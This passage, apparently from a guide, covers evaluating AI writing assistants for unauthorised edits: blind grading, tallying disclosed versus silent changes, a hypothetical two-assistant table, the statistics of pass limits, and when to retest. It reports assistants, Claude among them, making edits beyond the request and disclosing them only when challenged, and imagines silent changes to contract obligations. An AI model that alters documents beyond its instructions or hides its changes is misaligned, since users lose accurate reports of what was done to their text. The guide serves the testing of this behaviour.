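A comma that alters what a clause requires belongs in the first row. Two people should grade the changes without knowing which assistant made them, and settle any disagreements before they see the totals.

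The results should also separate disclosed changes from silent ones. A change counts as disclosed only if the assistant reports what it changed and where, before anyone asks. "I made some small improvements throughout" would not help a user find the altered obligation. Claude admitted most of the overrides that AlShikh challenged, but a user who did not suspect a change would never have seen those admissions.

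Suppose two assistants complete all 360 runs:

| Result | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised edits | 540 | 36 |
| Average per output | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Critical changes, disclosed | 2 | 0 |
| Critical changes, silent | 0 | 9 |
| Documents with a silent critical change | 0 of 24 | 2 of 24 |

Assistant B has a much better average than A, but it altered obligations in two documents without telling the user. Both assistants fail the strict limit on critical changes. A firm whose lawyers always read the assistant's replies might decide to allow disclosed changes, and A would then pass. The firm would need to decide this before the test and accept that its lawyers will spend time undoing A's many small edits. For an internal newsletter that an editor checks line by line, B could be the better choice.

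An average can also hide one badly damaged document. Laban and colleagues set the mark for "ready" at an average of 98% for each kind of document, usually taken over six documents. Five perfect scores and one of 88% would meet it.

A limit of zero is clear, but passing it doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. An assistant that makes a critical change in 1% of outputs at random would have only a 2.7% chance of getting through 360 runs without one (0.99^360). If it instead fails every time on 1% of documents and never on the others, it would have a 79% chance of passing, because the test contains only 24 documents (0.99^24). Anyone who sends out contracts without reading them would need a much larger test, though in most offices it would be easier to have someone read the diff.

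If the limit is a failure rate above zero, the whole plausible range for the assistant's true rate should fall below it, not just the observed rate. For example, if an assistant fails on two of 24 documents, its observed rate is 8.3%, but its true rate could be as high as 27%, so the test doesn't establish that it meets a limit of 10%.

### When to run the test again

A result applies to one combination of model, harness, instructions and settings. The tester should repeat the test when the company offers a new version of the model, or when the harness's editing method, the standing instructions, the effort level or the output limit changes. The tester also needs new test items for a new kind of document or for much longer documents.

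A service may change without notice, so it is worth running a smaller test every month. Six of the 24 documents, with the same three requests and five runs of each, would give 90 outputs. This is enough to detect a large change, such as an assistant starting to regenerate whole files, but not a small rise in rare errors. Any serious new failure should trigger the full test.

The comparison with earlier results should again be document by document. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses paired comparisons of this kind, also compares a model with itself, and sets limits in advance for what counts as equivalent. A tester could, for instance, accept a new version only if the plausible range for the change in serious failures rules out a rise of more than five percentage points. Finding "no significant difference" is weaker evidence, since the test may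 have been too small to detect one.

If only the scorer changes, the tester can rescore the saved outputs instead of running the assistant again. An LLM judge can change when its developer updates it, so the tester should run the fake editors and the labelled changes through the scorers before each new round.
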